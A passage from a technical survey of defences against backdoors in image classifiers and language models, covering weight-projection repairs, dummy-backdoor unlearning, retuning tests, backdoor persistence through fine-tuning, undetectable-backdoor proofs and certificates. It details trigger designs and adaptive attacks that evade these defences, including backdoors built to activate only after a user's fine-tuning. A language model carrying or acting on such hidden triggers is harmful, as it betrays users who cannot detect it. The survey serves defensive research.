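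The second row had to change from (1, 1) to (−3, −1), making the total edit about 1.4 times as large as the plain projection. In general, the edit is 1/‖u‖ times as large, so it grows with the overlap. If b lay entirely among the refusal directions, u would be zero and no edit could meet both requirements. This may be why NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. On Qwen3-4B, two such backdoors still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time after the edit.

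Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so they also fit a small correction at each layer to keep the refusal components close to their original values. With the full method, harmful answers in the Gemma test rose by 5.8 points instead of 14. Extending the edit to all layers reduced the rise to 2.1 points and removed the backdoor completely, but increased the loss of general ability from 0.2% to 4.1%.

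A defender who knows the trigger can use a simpler method: add it to ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them normally. Attacks succeeded far less often on average after NEEDLE than after this fine-tuning, at 1.7% against 29.4% on Gemma and 5.0% against 29.6% on Qwen. But the whole difference comes from backdoors that insert a secret key into code. The fine-tuning used general instructions for every attack, while NEEDLE estimated its direction for these backdoors from coding prompts. On the other four attacks, fine-tuning did better, with average success rates of 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, against 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE.

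NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes less of the model's other behaviour. When fine-tuning removed backdoors that cause refusals, harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. NEEDLE also changed the model's word probabilities on clean prompts much less.

It isn't entirely clear what the projection removes. NEEDLE estimates the direction by averaging over the tokens of the responses, and in most of the tests the triggered responses contain a fixed phrase. When Kim and colleagues instead estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, attack success on Gemma stayed at 100%. The edit may therefore work partly by blocking the attacker's phrase rather than the model's response to the trigger. A backdoor that produces varied harmful output would be a harder test.

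One of the attacks is named after *Sleeper Agents* and, like the attack in that paper, uses a date as its trigger ("Current year: 2024"). However, the models learned it in a short fine-tuning run and had no safety training afterwards. Kim and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade NEEDLE.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean start

Even if the trigger is secret, the pretrained weights are often public, which lets the defender compute the suspect model's task vector, written here as ΔW. Both OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify edit ΔW and leave the pretrained weights unchanged. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength.

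Yang and colleagues study models that describe images and answer questions about them. In their main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, a small network that passes image features to the language model. They found that backdoored and clean fine-tuning change the weights along mostly the same directions. After the best possible matching between the two sets, most backdoored directions were within 30° of their clean counterparts. One was more than 70° away, and removing it disabled the backdoor. Yang and colleagues call such directions hijacked.

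OrthoPurify finds them in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained weights for eight steps on clean examples.
2. Take the ten strongest input directions of this clean change, and the ten strongest of the suspect's change.
3. Match the two sets as closely as possible, and put every suspect direction that is still more than 50° from its match into a matrix D.
4. Replace the suspect weights W with W − ΔW·DDᵀ.

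Eight steps are far too few to learn the task, but the main directions of the change settle almost at once. After two steps, the hijacked directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

The attacks made the models output "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained the trigger. OrthoPurify reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. The ordinary task score fell by more than three points in only three of them. The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card for LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models.

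A control experiment supports the explanation. Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the suspect model's ten strongest. Attack success with the patch trigger averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 39 points across random draws, so the result depends on which directions are removed, not just how many.

However, finding a hijacked direction does not prove that a model has a backdoor. OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in models fine-tuned only on clean data. After these directions were removed, three of the four clean models scored slightly higher, but LLaVA's question-answering accuracy fell from 71% to 67%.

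Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and, during training, penalises any part of ΔW outside the clean directions. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows attack success in percent for a patch trigger on LLaVA.

| Penalty λ | No defence | OrthoPurify at 50° | At 30° | At 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
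| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

At the default threshold of 50°, the defence fails against an attack that uses even a mild penalty. Yang and colleagues advise defenders who suspect such an attack to lower the threshold while checking performance on clean data. But defenders can't see whether the attack still succeeds, so they wouldn't know that 50° had failed. Starting at 20° would be safer, and it reduced performance only slightly on these captioning models. However, Yang and colleagues didn't report how a 20° threshold affects models that were never backdoored, and they tuned the attack with only one kind of trigger.

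They also tested an attacker who spreads the change over more directions to move the backdoor out of the strongest ten. OrthoPurify left attack success at 7.6% in one of these tests and 0% in the others.

### Comparing the suspect with known backdoors

ProtoPurify replaces the clean reference with examples of backdoors. The defender trains many pairs of clean and backdoored copies of a base model and computes the backdoor vector of each pair, as defined in the discussion of merging. Averaging the vectors for one dataset gives a prototype. To repair a suspect model, the defender picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to ΔW. Building the pool of prototypes takes a lot of training, but the defender can reuse it for every suspect model built on the same base, and each repair takes five to ten minutes.

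The repair skips the lowest layers, where ΔW and the prototype have little in common. In each remaining matrix, ProtoPurify splits ΔW into components λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where λᵢ is the strength. It scores each component by its overlap with the matching part P of the prototype,

cᵢ = |aᵢᵀPbᵢ|,

and multiplies the strength of the components with unusually high scores by 1 − α. With α = 1 this is a projection, and with α = 0.9 a tenth of the component remains. Chen and colleagues recommend values between these two.

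They tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on five text classification tasks with four attacks. They report in their abstract that attack success was below 10% and accuracy fell by less than 3%, but in the detailed results, attack success was below 10% in 16 of the 40 tests and reached 33% for one attack on Mistral. Accuracy fell by as much as 9.6 points. Attack success still dropped substantially, since most of the attacks had worked almost every time before.

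Chen and colleagues excluded prototypes built from the dataset under test, but their rule still allows prototypes built from the attack under test. The results on generated text are better evidence that prototypes work against other attacks. Using prototypes from classification tasks alone, ProtoPurify reduced the success rates of three attacks on chat models from 60–100% to 6–9%. One of these attacks spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, which none of the classification attacks does.

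The adaptive attacker in the ProtoPurify test strengthens the components that ProtoPurify would shrink. Doubling them made the model incoherent, so the attacker multiplied them by 1.2 instead. Attack success after the repair then averaged 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on the other, and stayed below 10% when the attacker knew the exact prototype. This is a weak test, because with α = 0.9 a component that starts 1.2 times as strong ends at 12% of its original strength instead of 10%, and with α = 1 it disappears either way. A better attacker would train the backdoor to share as little as possible with known backdoors, much as the attacker in the OrthoPurify test reduced the angles.

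### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Iwahana and colleagues also rely on similarity between backdoors, but they look for it in the model's activations. They measured how a trigger changes the activations in each layer, and compared the average changes for different triggers that made the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, these changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, and 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted word and a change of writing style. The models had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made the backdoors more alike than if an attacker and a defender had inserted them separately.

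Two backdoors might also look alike just because they produce similar answers. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues compared them with a jailbreak, a string of text that makes a model answer harmful requests without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where all three produced similar answers, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak.

To repair a finished model, the defender first fine-tunes it to answer harmful requests that contain a chosen word, "BadMagic", and to refuse those that don't. The defender then fine-tunes it to refuse the requests with "BadMagic" too. The defender uses 200 training examples of each kind, and the two stages together take less than nine minutes on one graphics card. In the tests, the attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure.

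| Attacker's trigger (Llama-3.1-8B) | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The figures are the percentage of triggered harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. Results on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were similar, though Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

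Iwahana and colleagues attribute the result to shared mechanisms, but a simpler explanation is possible for the random string. Before the defender planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those with no trigger. It had apparently learned to respond to odd inserted strings in general, so training it to refuse when a request contains one such string could easily affect its response to others. The comparison in the table can't show whether the dummy backdoor is necessary, because the ordinary fine-tuning used requests without any trigger, but running the second stage without the first would.

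The method's main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the attacker's backdoor unlocked harmful answers, removing the dummy reduced attack success only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and had no useful effect on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, but a language model can misbehave in too many ways to cover them all. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they suggest that an attacker could look for a backdoor whose effect on the activations differs from the dummy's.

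### Keeping the backdoor out during training

Someone who controls the training but doesn't trust the data can try to prevent a backdoor from forming. In a version of the dummy method for this case, the trainer mixes the dummy examples into the training data and removes the dummy backdoor at the end. This reduced attack success from 52–90% to 0–3% across three models and three kinds of trigger.

Another approach is to restrict where the weights can go. Fine-tuning often trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. A trainer who already has adapters A₁ to Aₙ from trusted sources could limit the new weights to

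W = W₀ + c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … + cₙAₙ

and train only the coefficients c. Poisoned data could then teach the model a backdoor only if some blend of trusted adapters already produced one. The restriction also applies to the legitimate task, so the model can't learn anything that needs a new direction.

The adaptive attack on OrthoPurify offers some evidence for this approach, although Yang and colleagues designed it for another purpose. Their penalty pushes the weight change towards the directions of a clean run. Even with no defence, the backdoor worked only 5.5% of the time at λ = 0.28 and never at λ = 0.3. Captioning scores at these settings were at least as high as without the penalty. A trainer could therefore use the attacker's penalty as a safeguard. Choosing λ would be difficult, because attack success was still 93.8% at λ = 0.27 and a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure when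 the backdoor stops working. The experiment covers only one model and one patch trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the model

NEEDLE needs the trigger, so a defender would first have to recover it with another method. Kim and colleagues point to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which extracts triggers from backdoored language models. If the recovered trigger is wrong or incomplete, NEEDLE will estimate the wrong direction.

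Kim and colleagues translated backdoor directions into words with a tool that estimates which words a direction in the residual stream makes more likely. For the backdoor that insults the user, the top words included "stupid" and "idiots". For the one that inserts a secret key, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are parts of the trigger. Random directions gave unrelated words.

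Kim and colleagues used the trigger to find the direction, so their method cannot yet discover a trigger. OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify find their directions without the trigger. If those directions could be translated in the same way, a defender might learn what the backdoor does and could then test whether the repair had removed it.

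## How can a defender tell that a backdoor is gone?

A defender who recovers the trigger can test whether it still works after repairing the model. Even if the trigger fails every time, a weakened backdoor may remain in the weights, and a little more training could restore it.

Part of a backdoor can remain in the weights even when the attack success rate is zero. Suppose a clean input to Manoj and Blum's linear classifier scores −4 and the trigger adds 10k, where k is the share of the backdoor left in the weights. The label flips only if k exceeds 0.4, so the attack success rate is zero at both k = 0.35 and k = 0. But raising k by just over 0.05 restores the backdoor from k = 0.35, compared with just over 0.4 from k = 0.

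### The retuning test

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) measures how quickly repaired image classifiers relearn their backdoors. The retuning test trains a repaired model for five passes over a small set of images, nearly all clean. For CIFAR-10, the set has 1,000 images, and one to ten of them carry the trigger and the attacker's label.

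They tested five existing repairs. ANP prunes the model, and FT-SAM fine-tunes it. I-BAU trains the model against adversarial perturbations. Feature-shift tuning (FST) pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values during fine-tuning. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The table gives attack success in percent before and after retuning, for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The label-consistent attack puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's target class.

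| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 / 100 | 0.3 / 54.9 | 0.4 / 82.7 | 0.9 / 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 / 100 | 5.8 / 100 | 1.6 / 94.0 | 2.5 / 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 |
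| FST | 0.8 / 100 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 2.5 / 68.6 | 2.6 / 100 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.1 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 4.9 / 8.3 |

All five existing repairs brought attack success below 6%, but retuning raised it to at least 55% in every case. Across the datasets and networks that Min and colleagues tried, attack success after retuning averaged about 82% for models repaired with ANP and about 85% for those repaired with FST.

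### Why the test needs controls

The retuning images contain the trigger, so any network might learn the backdoor from them. The clean network, which never had a backdoor, learns very little of it this way. Min and colleagues used few triggered images to limit this learning. They note that ten images with the BadNets patch would have significantly raised the clean network's attack success, and the test could then no longer distinguish a surviving backdoor from a newly learned one.

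The other control is a backdoored network repaired by fine-tuning it for 20 passes on clean images, with the true trigger added to a tenth of them and the correct labels kept. It passed the test, so a network can lose a backdoor in a way that retuning doesn't easily reverse. However, this network was trained to classify triggered images correctly, so it may resist relearning the backdoor because it has learned to ignore this particular trigger, which a clean network has not. On the Blended attack, retuning produced slightly less of a backdoor in it than in the network that never had one.

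An attacker usually can't retrain a model that a user has already repaired, so Min and colleagues also tried to revive backdoors by changing only the input. They added a small perturbation to each triggered image so that the repaired model would respond as its retuned copy does. Changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. Their first version also fooled clean models, as ordinary adversarial examples do, so they added a penalty that mostly prevented this. An attacker needs the repaired weights to make the retuned copy. Without them, the attacker would have to prepare the perturbations on a different model, and perturbations made for one repaired model succeeded against the others 32% of the time on average.

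### Repairs that stop too early

To explain the results, Min and colleagues blended the weights W₀ of a backdoored model with the weights W₁ of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

This path is a straight line, unlike a trained Bézier path. With the existing repairs, attack success rose above 20% when the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With the true-trigger repair, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the existing repairs stop soon after the trigger stops working, leaving the weights too close to the backdoored model along this line.

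The linear classifier suggests that the true-trigger repair does something stronger than removal. If the repaired model has a share k₁ of the backdoor, the blend has

k = (1 − t) + t·k₁.

After an exact removal, k₁ is 0 and the trigger works again once t falls below 0.6. For the trigger to keep failing down to t = 0.2, k₁ has to be −2, so the trigger pushes inputs away from the attacker's class twice as hard as it used to push them towards it. Deep networks aren't linear, but a model can evidently be far from the backdoored one without being close to a clean one.

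Min and colleagues also conclude that the backdoored and repaired models lie in different basins, because error on the attacker's task rises between them. But a repaired model fails that task by design, so the error must rise on the way to it even if there is no loss barrier.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues use this explanation to design a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It starts from BTI's reconstruction of the trigger, adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, and keeps their correct labels. Each training step then has two parts:

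1. Move from the current weights W a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights: W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
2. Compute the gradient at W̃ on the clean and triggered images, and apply it to W.

The procedure resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, except that the temporary step goes towards the backdoored model rather than towards higher loss. In the linear example, suppose the temporary step raises k by 0.3. At k = 0.35, ordinary training on triggered images has little left to correct. PAM measures the gradient at k = 0.65, where the trigger still works, so it keeps lowering k until it is around 0.1.

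BTI and PAM use the same kind of reconstructed trigger, but in the tests above BTI's models regained at least 69% attack success and PAM's at most 8.3%, so PAM's extra step seems to matter. Across four combinations of network and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, attack success against PAM's models after retuning averaged between 3.7% and 5.0%. It averaged 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, where the SSBA attack succeeded 14.3% of the time.

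PAM reduced clean accuracy by about two points on the ResNet-18 in the table, three on CIFAR-100 and five on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the others. A user wouldn't know which attack to prepare for, but results changed little once ρ was above 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ until clean accuracy falls to a chosen minimum.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

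How well PAM works depends on how well it reconstructs the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the retuning test to ten attacks, some of which use triggers that overlap with ordinary image features. Refool, for example, adds what looks like a reflection in a window. Adaptive-Blend makes triggered images hard to tell apart from clean ones inside the network. The table gives attack success after retuning, in percent, for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the average after the repair, compared with 90.3% before.

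| Repair | BadNets | Refool | SIG | Narcissus | Adaptive-Blend | Average, ten attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 3.6 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 99.3 | 62.6 | 51.4 | 86.3 |
| PAM | 58.1 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 45.2 | 83.1 |
| BI-BAU | 3.6 | 11.6 | 33.8 | 20.9 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 84.2 |
| True trigger | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.4 |

Their own method is BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning). They argue that unlearning should change the weights along the direction in which the backdoor changed them, and not along the directions that the ordinary task uses. As the linear classifier showed, clean images alone can't correct the weights in the trigger's direction. The defender therefore needs images that the backdoor causes the model to misclassify but that a clean model would classify correctly.

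The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a stand-in and alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean image, search for a perturbation that fools the original backdoored model but leaves the image recognisable to the model under repair. The search also favours perturbations that move the image's features in the direction in which the two models' last layers differ.
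2. Train the model under repair to classify the perturbed images correctly, with a penalty on changes to weights that matter for clean images.

The stand-in should become more like a clean model as the repair goes on, which improves the perturbations. The version in the table doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's class.

BI-BAU nearly matches the true-trigger repair on average, but it lowers clean accuracy by six points, twice as much as that repair does. On a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 87.1%. Attack success after retuning the transformer averaged 19.3% and reached 55% for BadNets.

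Some of these figures conflict with the earlier tests. In Min and colleagues' experiments with BadNets, attack success after retuning was 100% for ANP and 3.9% for PAM. Here it was 3.6% for ANP and 58.1% for PAM, so the outcome evidently depends on details such as the original training and the exact retuning set. The true-trigger repair also failed on Refool. Either the repair left part of that backdoor in place, or the retuning set was large enough to teach the backdoor to any network. Retuning a network that never had the backdoor would show which explanation is right.

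### Retuning language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied the test to adapters for language models, mainly the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They repaired each backdoored adapter, using methods including neuron pruning, NEEDLE and several other projections, and then trained it on five poisoned examples. Most of the repairs had reduced attack success to zero or nearly zero, but one pass over the five examples brought it back to between 92% and 100%.

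Projections are easy to reverse because they remove only part of the backdoor. An adapter adds B(Ax) to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. Projecting a direction out of B stops the adapter from writing along it, but A still responds to the trigger. The gradient for B is proportional to g(Ax)ᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. This can point along the deleted direction whenever Ax is nonzero, so the first training step can start to reconnect the trigger to that direction.

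Five examples can also teach a clean model the backdoor if training runs slightly longer. The base model without any adapter had 0% attack success after one pass through the examples and 100% after two. A retuning test on this model can therefore reveal a leftover backdoor only if training stops before the end of the second pass.

A model can also relearn a backdoor more slowly than a clean one. An adapter trained on ordinary data had 42% attack success after two passes. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's output directions without changing the size of its weights, attack success rose to 100%, so the resistance came from what the adapter had learned. Their own repair, which deletes several directions at both ends of the adapter and adds some from a benign one, had 0% attack success after one pass and 43% after two, in a test with 50 prompts and three runs. Passing a relearning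 test therefore depends on both how much of the backdoor is left and what else the model has learned.

Yang and colleagues got a better result for OrthoPurify, their projection for models that describe images. They retuned repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Attack success was high again after 50 samples in models repaired by pruning, but it rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. They take this to mean that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Showing that would require a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor, and they compared only backdoored models with and without repairs.

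### Do backdoors survive a user's own fine-tuning?

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on clean data, which might remove a backdoor by accident. Several 2026 tests measured how often this happens. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned backdoored coding models on examples of completed software tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents.

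*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a test in which a backdoored language model learned to classify news. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, using 25 passes over clean data. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on five image datasets.

| Test | Model and backdoor | Attack success after clean training (%) |
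|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter coding agent | 20 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter coding agent | 8 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter agent, backdoor strengthened before release | 76 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter agent, trigger found in ordinary text | 92.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter agent, rare string as trigger | 10.5 |
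| *MetaBackdoor* | Language model retrained on news topics | about 40 |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | Learning rate of 0.00003 or less | 99–100 |
| *Thinking Wrong in Silence* | Learning rate of 0.0001 | 0–69 |
| Li and colleagues | CLIP, ordinary patch, datasets new to the attacker | 4–64 |
| Li and colleagues | CLIP, ordinary patch, new classes from known datasets | 69–99 |
| Li and colleagues | CLIP, backdoor designed to appear after fine-tuning | over 99 |

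In the coding agents, the first stage of training reduced attack success from 100% to 20% in the smaller model and 7% in the larger one. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these figures. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command, so a single attempt succeeds less often. Models pretrained without the poison never produced the command.

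The last row is the clearest case against relying on a low attack success rate. Before fine-tuning, that backdoor's trigger worked less than 1% of the time, so even a user who had the trigger and tested it on the downloaded model would have seen almost no effect. The user's own training on clean data would then have activated the backdoor.

Fine-tuning that aims to remove an unknown backdoor works better, but not reliably. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the dummy-backdoor defence on an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools. Planting the defender's backdoor on top of the attacker's erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. Fifteen backdoors persisted in full, and in 19 cases the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action instead.

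Training away the defender's backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. Attack success for the original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the model learned to mention the trigger and refuse.

Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired model with a tool that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. Words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the model behaved normally. These words might be a remnant of the backdoor, but similar words had also appeared before the repair for an input without the trigger, so their presence doesn't show that the trigger could work again.

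### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Retuning a model to check for a backdoor requires knowing the trigger. A user can plant a backdoor of their own, repair the model and retune it to find out how well the repair works in general, but this doesn't show whether the downloaded model still contains a backdoor that someone else planted. A test that needed only the weights would be more useful, but cryptographers have shown that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test of this kind can work for every model.

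Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One is that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers can't tell the backdoored version from the original. A tester who reads the weights could easily find this backdoor.

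In the other result, the tester can see all the weights and the training data. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and to a related type of model with random features. For the networks, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell whether random noise has slightly greater variance along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates, a problem called sparse PCA detection. This assumption follows from another conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a small group of points, all connected to each other, has been hidden in a large random graph.

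The strength of such a guarantee depends on the tester's advantage, which is the difference between how often the tester flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. An advantage of 0 means the tester does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the advantage in the second result shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not as fast as cryptographers normally require.

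In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to pretrained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA detection is hard. They compare the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to some of its weights. If the clean model classifies inputs by a large enough margin, the noisy copy makes the same predictions, so they argue that a fair test must accept it as clean. They prove that no efficient test that accepts the noisy copy can reliably reject the backdoored model.

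Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this added noise. A platform could therefore refuse every model whose weights look artificially noisy, which would exclude some harmless models but might also exclude this attack. The theorem doesn't rule out such a policy, because it compares the backdoored model only with clean models with added noise.

In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on a ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a vision transformer. Across these experiments and those on two other datasets, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Fine-tuning reduced attack success in only some cases.

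Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. A drop near 8.5 points would be a sign of tampering to anyone who knew the original model's accuracy. In the theory, the reference model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so a large drop also suggests that the guarantee, which holds as layers become very wide, may not fully apply at these sizes.

Eggen and colleagues built backdoors for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer without adding such noise, and report high attack success with little loss of accuracy. Pruning, clipping the weights, adding noise to them and two methods of reconstructing triggers could not remove the backdoor without ruining the model. For these backdoors, however, they only conjecture that detection is intractable, and surviving five defences is much weaker evidence than a proof about every efficient test.

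### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their methods use the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

For example, suppose the correct answer for x is 3x modulo 7, meaning the remainder after dividing 3x by 7, and an attacker has made the model give a wrong answer at x = 2. The defender picks a random number r, say 4, and queries the model at x + r = 6 and at r = 4. The model returns 4 and 5. Their difference is −1, which equals 6 modulo 7. This is the correct answer for x = 2, and the defender got it without sending the model the input that the attacker chose.

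Each of the two queries is a random number on its own, so the attacker can't steer either towards the backdoor. In a larger problem where the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes errors much rarer. The procedure works without the defender learning whether the model had a backdoor.

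The theorems cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function made up mostly of a few simple waves. For these tasks, the guarantee holds even against undetectable backdoors. No comparable guarantee is known for recognising photographs or writing text, where the correct answers for two random inputs don't combine to give the answer for a third.

### Certificates

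A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed a particular prediction. Maurice Weber and colleagues introduced one of the first for backdoors, called RAB, in 2020. RAB adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the training images, trains a network, repeats this many times and takes a vote. With two classes, if the winning class has a share p of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

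√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where δᵢ is the attacker's change to the i-th of r poisoned images and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The prediction on a triggered test image is then the same as if the training images had never contained the trigger.

The certificate covers only tiny changes. With σ = 1, which is as large as the whole range of a pixel value, and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 2.33. If the attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, each change can have a length of at most 2.33/√2500, or about 0.047, which is enough to alter one colour value of one pixel by 12 of its 255 steps. A patch of three by three pixels that changes each of its 27 values by half their range has a length of 2.6, more than fifty times that limit. The certificate wouldn't cover this patch even if the attacker poisoned only one image, because the limit would then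 be 2.33.

Other certificates limit the number of poisoned images instead of the size of the change. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote. An extra image can affect only one network, so it can reduce the winning class's lead by at most two votes. On CIFAR-10, the method certified at least half of the test images against nine added images, compared with the 2,500 in a typical backdoor experiment.

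*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same whenever an attacker changes the training set by at most R and the test image by at most ρ. The method randomises both training and prediction. It uses differential privacy, a theory of how much changing some of the data can alter the probabilities of a random procedure's outcomes.

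Suppose the procedure chooses the correct class 90% of the time and its nearest rival 10%, and no allowed attack can lower the probability of any event by more than a factor of 1.65. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 0.9/1.65, or 0.545, which leaves at most 0.455 for the rival, so the correct class still wins. This argument works for factors up to 1.8.

In the simplest calculation, the factors for successive poisoned images multiply. For 2,500 images to stay within a total factor of 1.8, each could contribute a factor of only about 1.0002, so the training could depend only very slightly on any one image. The 2026 method tracks the probabilities more precisely and can therefore certify larger attacks than earlier methods based on differential privacy, but poisoned images and changes to the test image still count toward the same limit. It works with Deep Partition Aggregation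 and with a noisy form of SGD, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Like the earlier certificates, it requires control of the original training, so it can't certify a model a user has downloaded.

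## Does adversarial robustness survive fine-tuning on a new task?

Many users adapt a downloaded classifier to a new task, such as telling bird species apart. They replace its last layer, the classification head, with one whose weights start out random, and then fine-tune on their own images. They may fine-tune a robust model on clean images, a robust model on attacked images, or an ordinary model on attacked images, and the results differ a great deal.

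### A robust model fine-tuned on clean images

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues observed in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) that robust networks contain robust features, and that a new head trained on these features inherits the robustness. If no allowed change to an image moves its final features by more than a distance r, and the head's weight vectors for any two classes are at most D apart, then an attack can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most D·r. With r = 0.1 and D = 5, an image keeps its label if the correct class leads by more than 0.5. This argument holds only while the layers below the head stay frozen, because retraining them can increase r.

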